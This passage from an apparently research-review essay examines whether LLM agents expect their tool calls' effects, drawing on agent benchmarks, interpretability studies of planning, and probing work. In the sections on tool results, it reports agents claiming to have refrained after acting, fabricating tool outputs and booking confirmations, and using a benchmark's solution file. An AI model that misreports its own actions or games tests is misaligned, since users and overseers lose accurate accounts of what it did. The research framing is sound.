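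Suppose an agent deletes a build cache and the next build takes twenty seconds. The agent may have expected ninety and decided, without saying so, that it was wrong about the cache. We might then wrongly conclude that it had expected nothing. An experimenter can check by asking the agent to predict the effect of the next deletion. If it has revised its belief, it should predict a fast build.

### Whether reasoning helps agents notice

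Kraishan compared three reasoning models with instruction-tuned models from the same families, which answer without long deliberation. The reasoning models treated faulty results as problems 9.3 percentage points less often, although they seem better placed to compare a result with what they expected. They changed their next action 10.4 points more often but were no more likely to leave the environment in the right state. The difference in noticing faulty results was clearest for Qwen, at 16.6 points, and too small to be reliable for DeepSeek.

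In other experiments, agents did better with reasoning. When Kaynar and colleagues removed the written reasoning from their agents, fabrication rose from 17.3% to 25.6%. Yang and colleagues found that Qwen models with reasoning repeated fewer plausible false results from all three tools. In the experiment by Engländer and colleagues, gpt-oss-120b used the solution file in 11% of Terminal-Bench runs with low reasoning effort and 37% with high effort.

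Part of the disagreement may come from what each study measured. Kraishan notes that he counted an agent as not noticing a fault if it noticed but didn't mention it. The Qwen traces show that a reasoning model can discuss a conflict at length and then leave it out of its answer. If this also happened in Kraishan's trials, his reasoning models may have noticed more faults than they reported. They were more likely to change course, which fits this explanation, but three pairs of models are too few to settle the matter.

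### Actions that fail without an error

None of these results directly shows what an agent expects its own action to change. A direct test would have the tool report that it deleted the cache file but leave the file in place. The agent would then have to notice the fast build and trace it back to the deletion. The regenerated-file test goes further by changing what a deletion causes. The four studies by Kraishan, Yang, Kaynar, Engländer and their colleagues don't report results for writes that silently fail.

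*Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (Gurram, 2026) reports an experiment in which agents used simulated calendar, weather, medical and shopping tools. Software changed one detail of each agent's first call before executing it, for instance by moving a date 180 days. The agent could detect the change only from the result. With the same models and tasks, the share of wrong outcomes rose from 52.4% without interference to 74.5% with it. Among runs in which the changed call executed without an error, the rise was 44.7 percentage points. Agents therefore often failed to notice, or at least to repair, the difference between what they had requested and what the software had done. But the figures combine actions such as bookings and deletions with requests for information such as weather reports, so they don't measure how often agents failed to notice that an action had the wrong effect.

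In *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026), a program separate from the agent checks the environment after each action. It reports that the intended effect has occurred, hasn't occurred, or isn't yet clear, since some changes take time to appear. The expectation in such a system belongs to whoever wrote the check. It would more plausibly be the coding agent's own if the agent, without being told to, listed the folder after deleting the cache and investigated when the file was still there. The agent might still be repeating a routine from its training data, so the best test would use an unfamiliar tool and require the agent to work out what to check.

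In one of Kaynar and colleagues' additional tests, agents changed their environment to get round a fault. In some tasks, the operating system refused to let the agent read a file. When the researchers allowed agents to change the file's permissions, DeepSeek-V4's success rate on these tasks rose from 9.7% to 81.9%, while Llama-3.1-8B's rose only from 0% to 4.2%. Changing permissions helps here only because it lets the agent read the file on its next attempt. DeepSeek-V4 behaved as it would if it believed this, but programming guides recommend this fix so often that the error message alone might have prompted it.

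Agents don't seem to be more careful when a task involves changing something than when it only asks for information. In *AgentAbstain*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave 17 models tasks they should have declined, for example because the instructions contradicted each other or a tool had failed. The models refused or asked for clarification in 63.0% of the tasks that involved changing something and 62.0% of those that asked only for information. When the reason to stop emerged during the task, 74% of the failures came after the agent had seen it in a tool result.

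In 2.6% of runs, the agent acted and then claimed that it had refrained. For GPT-5.1, this happened in about one in ten runs where the task involved changing something. The agent's own command was in the context, so it had the evidence to describe its action correctly. An agent that represents an effect as its own shouldn't make this claim, unless it is writing a standard refusal without consulting what it did.

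### Results of tool calls that never ran

Agents sometimes report a result without having called the tool. Gurram tested 13 models and found this in 0% to 42.5% of each model's runs. Much of it happened because the harness accepted a final answer without executing the tool request that came before it. For example, a model would write a request for the weather in Mumbai and then, in the same text, a final answer with a temperature. A harness that stops the model's text after each tool call prevents this, so the rates are weak evidence about agents in other systems.

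These answers are still relevant to whether a model distinguishes a predicted observation from a real one. If the model keeps generating text after a tool call, it can write the tool's output itself, and everything it writes next builds on that output. This resembles the self-delusion that Ortega and colleagues describe.

But the model may just be continuing a transcript in which a weather report usually follows a request for one. To find out, an experimenter could run the request after all and show the agent a temperature different from the one it wrote. If the agent had treated its own number as a real reading, it should try to explain why the two differ, whereas if it had treated the number as a guess, it should drop it.

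A false report of an action is different from a made-up temperature. Suppose the agent writes a command to book an appointment and immediately adds that it has booked the appointment, but the harness never executes the command. The command would normally have worked, whereas the model had no way of knowing the temperature in Mumbai. Someone who presses "send" and says "I've sent it" before the message has left is also reporting a prediction as a fact, because she believes that pressing the button sends the message. The agent's false report could likewise express a belief that its command books the appointment.

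When an agent says it has booked an appointment, it may be reporting what it believes its command did, or it may be producing a phrase that usually follows booking commands. An experimenter could test this by telling the agent that the calendar is in test mode and discards every new booking, then asking it to submit one anyway. If the agent's report depends on what it believes the command will do, it should say that it submitted the request but that no appointment will result. If the phrase follows from the command alone, the agent will again say that it has booked the appointment.

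## What the models' internals show about planning and expected outcomes

Researchers can also look for an expectation inside the model before it writes anything, because what an agent writes after a tool call isn't conclusive evidence of what it expected the call to do. Some of the clearest results are about words the model is about to write. Other studies have looked for a model's representations of its environment.

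### Choosing a rhyme before starting the line

Researchers at Anthropic gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and the model continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". It could have written this line word by word and picked a rhyme only at the end, or it could have picked "rabbit" first and written the line to lead up to it. Nainani, Watts and colleagues call the first strategy improvisation and the second planning in *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025).

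To find out which strategy Haiku used, the researchers broke down its activations into features, components that each tend to become active for one recognisable concept. At the line break, before the model began the second line, features for both "rabbit" and "habit" were active. When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features, the line ended in "a powerful habit" instead. The words before the rhyme changed too, since "like a starving" fits "rabbit" but not "habit". When they added features for "rabbit" or "green" in 25 other poems, the model ended its line with the matching word 70% of the time. After an opening line about moonlight, for example, it wrote about "the path of a lone white rabbit".

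Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, use this result to define latent planning by two conditions. An internal representation must cause the model to write a particular word or concept later on (forward planning), and must also cause it to write earlier words that make the planned word fit (backward planning). Being able to predict the later word from the activations isn't enough. If a model is writing 0, 2, 4, 6, a probe could probably predict the next few numbers, but counting in twos doesn't require a plan. A model that has read "The capital of Texas" may already represent "Austin", and removing that representation may stop it from writing "Austin". But the model would have written "is" first whatever the capital was, so this isn't backward planning.

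### How "accountant" leads to "an"

Hanna and Ameisen tested the definition on five Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. In one task, the model completes the sentence "Someone who handles financial records is". The natural answer is "an accountant", but the model has to write the article first, and "an" is right only because of the word that comes after it.

They found the features with transcoders, which are small networks trained to imitate one part of each layer of the model. A transcoder takes that part's input h and computes

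z = f(W_enc h + b_enc)

and then approximates the part's output as W_dec z + b_dec. Training keeps most of the numbers in z at zero for any given input, so each number that isn't zero is a feature that researchers can try to interpret. They can also calculate how strongly each feature raises the activity of later ones.

In the 14-billion-parameter model, features for accounting are active at the word "is". They activate features that promote words beginning with "acc", and these activate features that promote "an". The model writes "an" and then "accountant".

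All five models usually wrote "a" where it was correct. Only the largest wrote "an" in more than 80% of the sentences that needed it, and the two smallest always wrote "a". When Hanna and Ameisen set the planning features to zero in sentences a model had got right, the model became less likely to write "an". When they multiplied the same features by five in sentences a model had got wrong, "an" became much more likely, even in the models with 4 and 8 billion parameters. Neither change had much effect where "a" was correct. Since "a" is far more common than "an", a model can usually get "a" right without planning.

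The features for "accountant" might have promoted "an" directly, because the two words often occur together. Hanna and Ameisen checked this by holding the other features fixed while changing the planning features. The effects were much weaker, so most of the influence seems to pass through the features for the article.

In another task, the models had to complete "There were 5 dogs but 4 left. Now there". The smaller models could work out that one dog remained, yet produced phrases such as "there are 1 dog". They had the information they needed but didn't use it when choosing the verb. This resembles GPT-4o choosing better clicks once WebDreamer made it write out what each click would do.

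The same models planned much less when they completed couplets. The largest model rhymed correctly about 60% of the time, but it mostly began the second line without a plan. Near the end of that line, it used information from the end of the opening line to find the sound it had to match. Hanna and Ameisen altered the features for the sound at the end of the opening line to match those of a different couplet, and the largest models produced the new rhyme about 40% of the time.

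To check for backward planning, Hanna and Ameisen removed the last word from two versions of the second line: the one the altered model had written and the one it would have written normally. The altered model was about equally likely to complete either line with the new rhyme. The alteration had changed the earlier words without making them any better suited to that rhyme. Hanna and Ameisen did find a few signs of planning over shorter distances, such as a feature for "night" that was active before the model wrote "in the night".

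Hanna and Ameisen suggest that ordinary training on text does little to encourage planning. Even if the model would have written "a" where the text has "an", training gives it the correct "an" before it predicts "accountant". In reinforcement learning, a model has to continue from its own mistakes, which may encourage planning more, though Hanna and Ameisen didn't test this.

### Different tests for a plan

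Nainani and colleagues test for planning by looking for a feature that promotes a particular later word while the model is about to write an earlier one. Suppressing that feature must change the next word and at least one word between it and the later word, and must remove the later word from the output. They exclude cases in which the later word already appears in the prompt or suppressing the feature produces nonsense.

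Gemma-2-2B, a much smaller model from Google, continued the carrot couplet with "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit." None of its features passed the test. The features for "habit" affected the output only just before the model wrote that word, so it seems to have improvised.

But the same model sometimes planned when it wrote code. In one task, it had to sort a list of pairs by their second element, which in Python means ending the command with `key=lambda x: x[1]`. A feature for the "1" was active before the model wrote the comma that introduces this part. When the researchers suppressed the feature, the model closed the bracket instead of writing the comma, and the program failed its test. In another task, suppressing a feature for the "2" in the formula `(n*(n+1)*(n+2))//6` made the model write a different calculation, which gave wrong answers.

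Nainani and colleagues require only that the words in between change, whereas Hanna and Ameisen also require the change to suit the planned word. This added requirement matters because the words in the Qwen couplets changed without setting up the rhyme. Suppressing a feature can also disturb a sentence for reasons unrelated to a plan. The sorting example is more convincing than a change of wording alone, because without a comma there would be nowhere to put the "1".

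Ma and Rui (2026) asked in *Where's the Plan?* whether models use the rhyme information that probes find at the line break. In larger models from the Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 families, probes at the line break predicted the coming rhyme much better than probes at the words that followed. In ordinary text, probes predicting eight tokens ahead did no better than guessing from word frequency.

Ma and Rui then ran each model on two opening lines with different rhyme sounds, copied the activations at the line break from one run into the other, and checked which sound the second line ended with. In Gemma-3-27B, copying the activations at layer 33 produced the rhyme from the copied run 63% of the time. In Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B, copying at the line break had almost no effect at any layer. Those models still took the rhyme from the last word of the opening line, so a probe at the line break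 would have detected a plan that had almost no influence on what they wrote.

In Gemma, most of the effect came through five attention heads, components that move information from one position in the text to another. Changing only what these heads carried from the last word to the line break produced the other rhyme 57% of the time. The main comparison used only five pairs of opening lines, and the success rate at layer 33 ranged from 40% to 90% across pairs. The measurements covered only the rhyme, so they show planning ahead but not whether Gemma chose the earlier words to prepare for the rhyme.

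### From planned words to expected effects

Haiku writes "rabbit" itself, but a build tool writes the build log. Suppose a coding agent represents the filename `build.cache` before it writes `rm build.cache`, and this representation helps it choose the right command. It could have the same representation and write the same command in a project whose build tool ignores the cache, where deleting the file wouldn't slow the build. So planning the words of a command isn't the same as predicting its effect.

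Planned words and expected effects also fail in different ways. If Haiku plans "rabbit" and writes something else, it has failed to carry out its plan, whereas an agent that expects a slow build and gets a fast one had a false expectation. *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior* (Friedman and Duede, 2026) discusses work by Williams that treats features like the one for "rabbit" as possible intentions, whose function is to make the world match their content. The representation of "rabbit" is closer to an intention in this sense than to a belief about an effect.

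One could reply that an output is the first effect of an action. A person who switches on a light first moves her finger, and an agent that deletes a file first writes a command. On this view, a model that writes "an" because "accountant" is coming already chooses one output for the sake of what will follow. This reply has some merit, because what the model writes next depends on what it has just written, so writing "an" makes "accountant" more likely. The planned word also affects the earlier choice, and many prediction experiments never tested for such an influence.

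But the model may not represent that writing "an" leads to "accountant". The features for "accountant" promote "an", and they could do so even if nothing in the model represented what would happen after "an". The response might be as automatic as an ant's response to oleic acid. An experimenter could test this by asking the model to write in an invented dialect that puts "a" before vowels and "an" before consonants. If the features for "accountant" then promoted "a", the connection would at least depend on what the model had learned about the rule.

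Even then, the rule would be about the model's own text. Once a harness runs a command, the result depends on things the model doesn't control, such as whether the project uses its cache. An agent might also plan the word "slower" before it writes "the next build will be slower", but that wouldn't show whether expecting a slower build had influenced its choice of command.

### Probing for states, goals and success

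The theorems about world models imply that a sufficiently capable agent's choices encode what its actions do, but they don't show where in the network this information is. In *A Close Look At World Model Recovery in Supervised Fine-Tuned LLM Planners*, Emami, Qiang and Graf (2026) looked for it at the tokens of the action itself. They trained Gemma-2-9B to write plans for stacking blocks and delivering packages, stopped its plans at random steps, added each possible next action in turn, and probed the model's activations as it read that action. Their data therefore contain many different actions from the same situation, which are needed to test whether predictions vary with the action.

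The probes distinguished valid actions from invalid ones almost perfectly from the middle layers onwards. They couldn't have done this from the command alone, because a block can be picked up only if the robot arm is empty and no other block is on top of it. The activations must also carry information about whether the action is valid in the current state.

The probes were less successful at reading the state that an action would produce. They correctly identified whether the arm would be empty, but did poorly on which block would be on top of which. The arm result is weaker evidence than it seems. The arm is always full after a valid "pick-up" or "unstack" and always empty after a valid "put-down" or "stack", so a probe could get this right by detecting the type of command. Predicting the whole arrangement of blocks also requires keeping track of earlier moves. Emami and colleagues conclude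 that the models had only partly learned how their environment works.

The models' plans didn't always reflect the information in their activations. Models trained on random moves with three to five blocks never reached the goal with six to ten blocks, although probes could still identify valid actions from their activations. Emami and colleagues didn't alter the activations to test whether the models used this information.

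The grid-world study, *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, also used probes to reconstruct the model's map of the grid before the model started to reason. The probes labelled around 70% of the squares correctly and placed the agent and the goal, on average, less than two squares from their true positions. The map represents the current grid and doesn't show what a move would change. Errors in the map may still explain some of the agent's mistakes, since about 58% of the moves that were wrong on the real grid would have been right on the reconstructed one.

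The researchers then copied in activations from a run where the agent or the goal was somewhere else on the grid. This changed the agent's choices only when they copied every layer at once, either at the tokens that described the grid or at the token just before the action. Copying every layer at the grid's tokens is almost the same as showing the model a different grid, and copying every layer just before the action may simply copy the other run's decision. Neither result shows that the map found by the probes guides the agent's choice.

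In *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026) studied games in which agents had to infer something hidden, such as an opponent's strategy, a card or a secret word. In the simplest games, the agent and its opponent choose A or B at the same time. In an invented example, A earns the agent 6 points if the opponent also plays A and 2 otherwise, while B always earns 4. If the agent expects the opponent to play A 70% of the time, A is worth 0.7 × 6 + 0.3 × 2 = 4.8 points, so the agent should play A. If it expects only 30%, A is worth 3.2 points, so it should play B.

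Just before the agent acted, probes could usually read the hidden information more accurately than the agent could state it when asked. Sobotka and colleagues then shifted the agent's activations towards a different opponent's strategy. In about 70% of trials, the agent's choices moved closer to those it made against an opponent who really played that way, compared with 50% by chance. The effect was much weaker in other settings. In a game about a secret word, and for one model in a poker game, the results were no better than chance.

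This comes close to altering an expected result, because how many points each choice should earn depends on the move the agent expects from its opponent. But the opponent moves at the same time as the agent and follows a fixed strategy, so the agent has to guess a move that it doesn't cause.

The agents also made poor use of the information in their own activations. They would have earned more in about 95% of the simplest games if they had always chosen the best response to what probes decoded from those activations. Perhaps this information was in a form the agents could not use. In a version where the agent had to work out which of two types of opponent it faced, larger models chose the best action most often in the condition where probes were worst at identifying the type. Sobotka and colleagues suggest that in this condition the models responded directly to the opponent's past moves,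 without first working out its type.

In *From Actions to Understanding*, Kaur, Padhi and colleagues (2026) used probes to predict from an agent's activations whether it was likely to succeed. They trained Llama-2-7B to do tasks in ScienceWorld and ALFWorld. They scored each step by having the agent continue from that point several times and averaging the results. The probes read the activations after the latest observation and before the next action. On the ALFWorld tests, the probes distinguished successful from failing steps 60% to 95% of the time, depending on the layer and the step.

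This signal concerns how the whole task is going. An agent that has just made several mistakes may be likely to fail whichever action it chooses next, so the signal needn't represent the effect of any one action. Shifting the activations towards success at the third step improved the agent's results in ScienceWorld by 1.1%. That is weak evidence that the signal affects behaviour, and it doesn't show that the agent chose differently because it expected a different result.

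| Study | What the probes read | Present before the action? | About the action's result? | Does changing it change the choice? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emami and colleagues | Valid actions and the resulting state | Read at the action's own tokens, before any result | Yes | Not tested |
| Grid-world study | The current grid and upcoming moves | Yes | No | Only when changed at every layer |
| Sobotka and colleagues | Hidden facts about the game | Yes | Only through the expected payoff | Often in the simplest games, less reliably elsewhere |
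| Kaur and colleagues | The chance of eventual success | Yes | Only for the task as a whole | Slightly better results, choices not reported separately |

### Whether internal evidence needs behaviour

Friedman and Duede argue that researchers can't identify beliefs, desires or intentions inside a model without also studying its behaviour in many contexts. One of their worries is that probes find the concepts researchers had in mind. A probe trained to separate true sentences from false ones might instead detect what experts widely believe, since most sentences would get the same label either way. Similarly, a probe for "slow build" might instead detect that something is wrong with the project.

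They also doubt that probes can distinguish belief from acceptance, a state the philosopher Michael Bratman described. To accept something is to treat it as good enough to act on, even without believing it. What we accept can vary with what is at stake, whereas our beliefs should change only with the evidence. Suppose the coding agent allows extra time for a build after deleting the cache. It may believe the build will be slow, or just be cautious because a timeout would lose an hour's work. If we make timeouts harmless, an agent that believes the build will be slow should still tell the user to come back later for the result, while an agent that was only being cautious has no reason to.

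The couplet raises a similar problem. Williams questioned whether the planned rhyme is an intention like ours, partly because a rhyme the model doesn't use still influences how it completes the line, which makes the model seem less committed to its choice than a person would be. Friedman and Duede reply that people often keep a fallback open while carrying out a plan. They think researchers need to see what the model does when circumstances change before deciding which description fits.

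In the grid-world study's test of this kind, the agent always collected the key when a locked door stood between it and the goal. When the researchers removed the door, it collected the now useless key in only 17% of runs. The agent evidently treated the key mainly as a means of reaching the goal. Yet 75% of its wrong moves in the grid without a door were towards the key, so the key's usefulness doesn't fully explain why the agent moved towards it. A probe that found only "go towards the key" couldn't have shown whether the agent did so because the key was useful or for some other reason.

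Friedman and Duede are right about what probes can show by themselves. Their argument is weaker against interventions, in which researchers alter an internal state and then observe the model's behaviour. Internal evidence can also help answer questions that behaviour leaves open. For example, Haiku and Gemma-2-2B both found a rhyme for the carrot couplet, but researchers had to examine their features to show that only Haiku had planned it. Friedman and Duede accept that internal methods can be useful but think that observed behaviour should supply the hypotheses, and they compare the alternative to trying to discover flight by studying a single ostrich feather.

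They also suggest that scientists can answer many of the most pressing questions about language models without deciding whether the models have mental states. That may be true of questions about how to steer a model or when to trust it. But a belief is a mental state, so we can't determine whether an agent believes that its action causes an effect without considering its mental states.

### Altering the expected result of a tool call

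None of these studies changed what an agent expected a tool call to do and then checked whether it chose a different call. An earlier experiment, in *Therefore I am. I Think*, changed the signal for the decision to call a tool, but a model could have that signal without expecting any particular result. The representational view of belief requires that the state representing the result influence the decision.

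An experiment could test this by giving an agent two unfamiliar commands, `purge` and `sweep`, which both remove old files. In some sessions, `purge` slows the next build, while `sweep` keeps it fast but deletes some useful reports. In others, the two commands swap effects. The agent can't tell which command does what from the names or its training data, so it tries both at the start of each session. The experimenter then trains a probe to read the expected build time from the agent's activations as it considers each command. A probe that detected only the command would fail, because each command leads to slow builds in some sessions and fast builds in others.

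In a session where `purge` is slow, the experimenter now shifts the agent's activations so that `purge` seems fast, without changing anything in its context. What the agent should do depends on what the user wants:

| What the user wants | Normal choice | Choice when `purge` seems fast |
|---|---|---|
| A finished build within five minutes | `sweep` | `purge` |
| The reports kept, with no deadline | `purge` | `purge` |
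| A slow, full rebuild to measure | `purge` | Look for another way |

The same change should make the agent choose `purge` more often when there is a deadline and less often when the user wants a slow rebuild. If it only made the agent more likely to write the word "purge", the agent would choose `purge` more often in both cases. An equally large change in a random direction should produce neither pattern.

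The experimenter has to alter the activations before the agent writes a forecast, or prevent it from writing one. If the agent has already written "`purge` will be slow" in its reasoning, it can reread that sentence, which may outweigh the altered activations. Copying every layer from a session in which `purge` was fast would be too crude, because it might replace the agent's decision along with its expectation.

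The experimenter can also check whether the alteration changed the agent's expectation. After the agent chooses `purge`, it receives the real log, which shows a slow build. If the agent now expects a fast build, the words in the log that report the delay should have higher surprisal than they would without the alteration. The agent might also investigate the delay. If the agent's choice changed but the surprisal of those words did not rise, the alteration probably affected the decision without changing the expectation.

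A positive result would be strong evidence that the agent's prediction guides its choice. To test whether the agent represents the effect as its own, the experimenter could add a second agent, as in the test with the regenerated file. A negative result would be harder to interpret. The probe might have found a copy of the information that the agent doesn't use, like the rhyme information at the line break in Qwen3-32B. Or the expectation might be spread over several layers, so that changing one has little effect.
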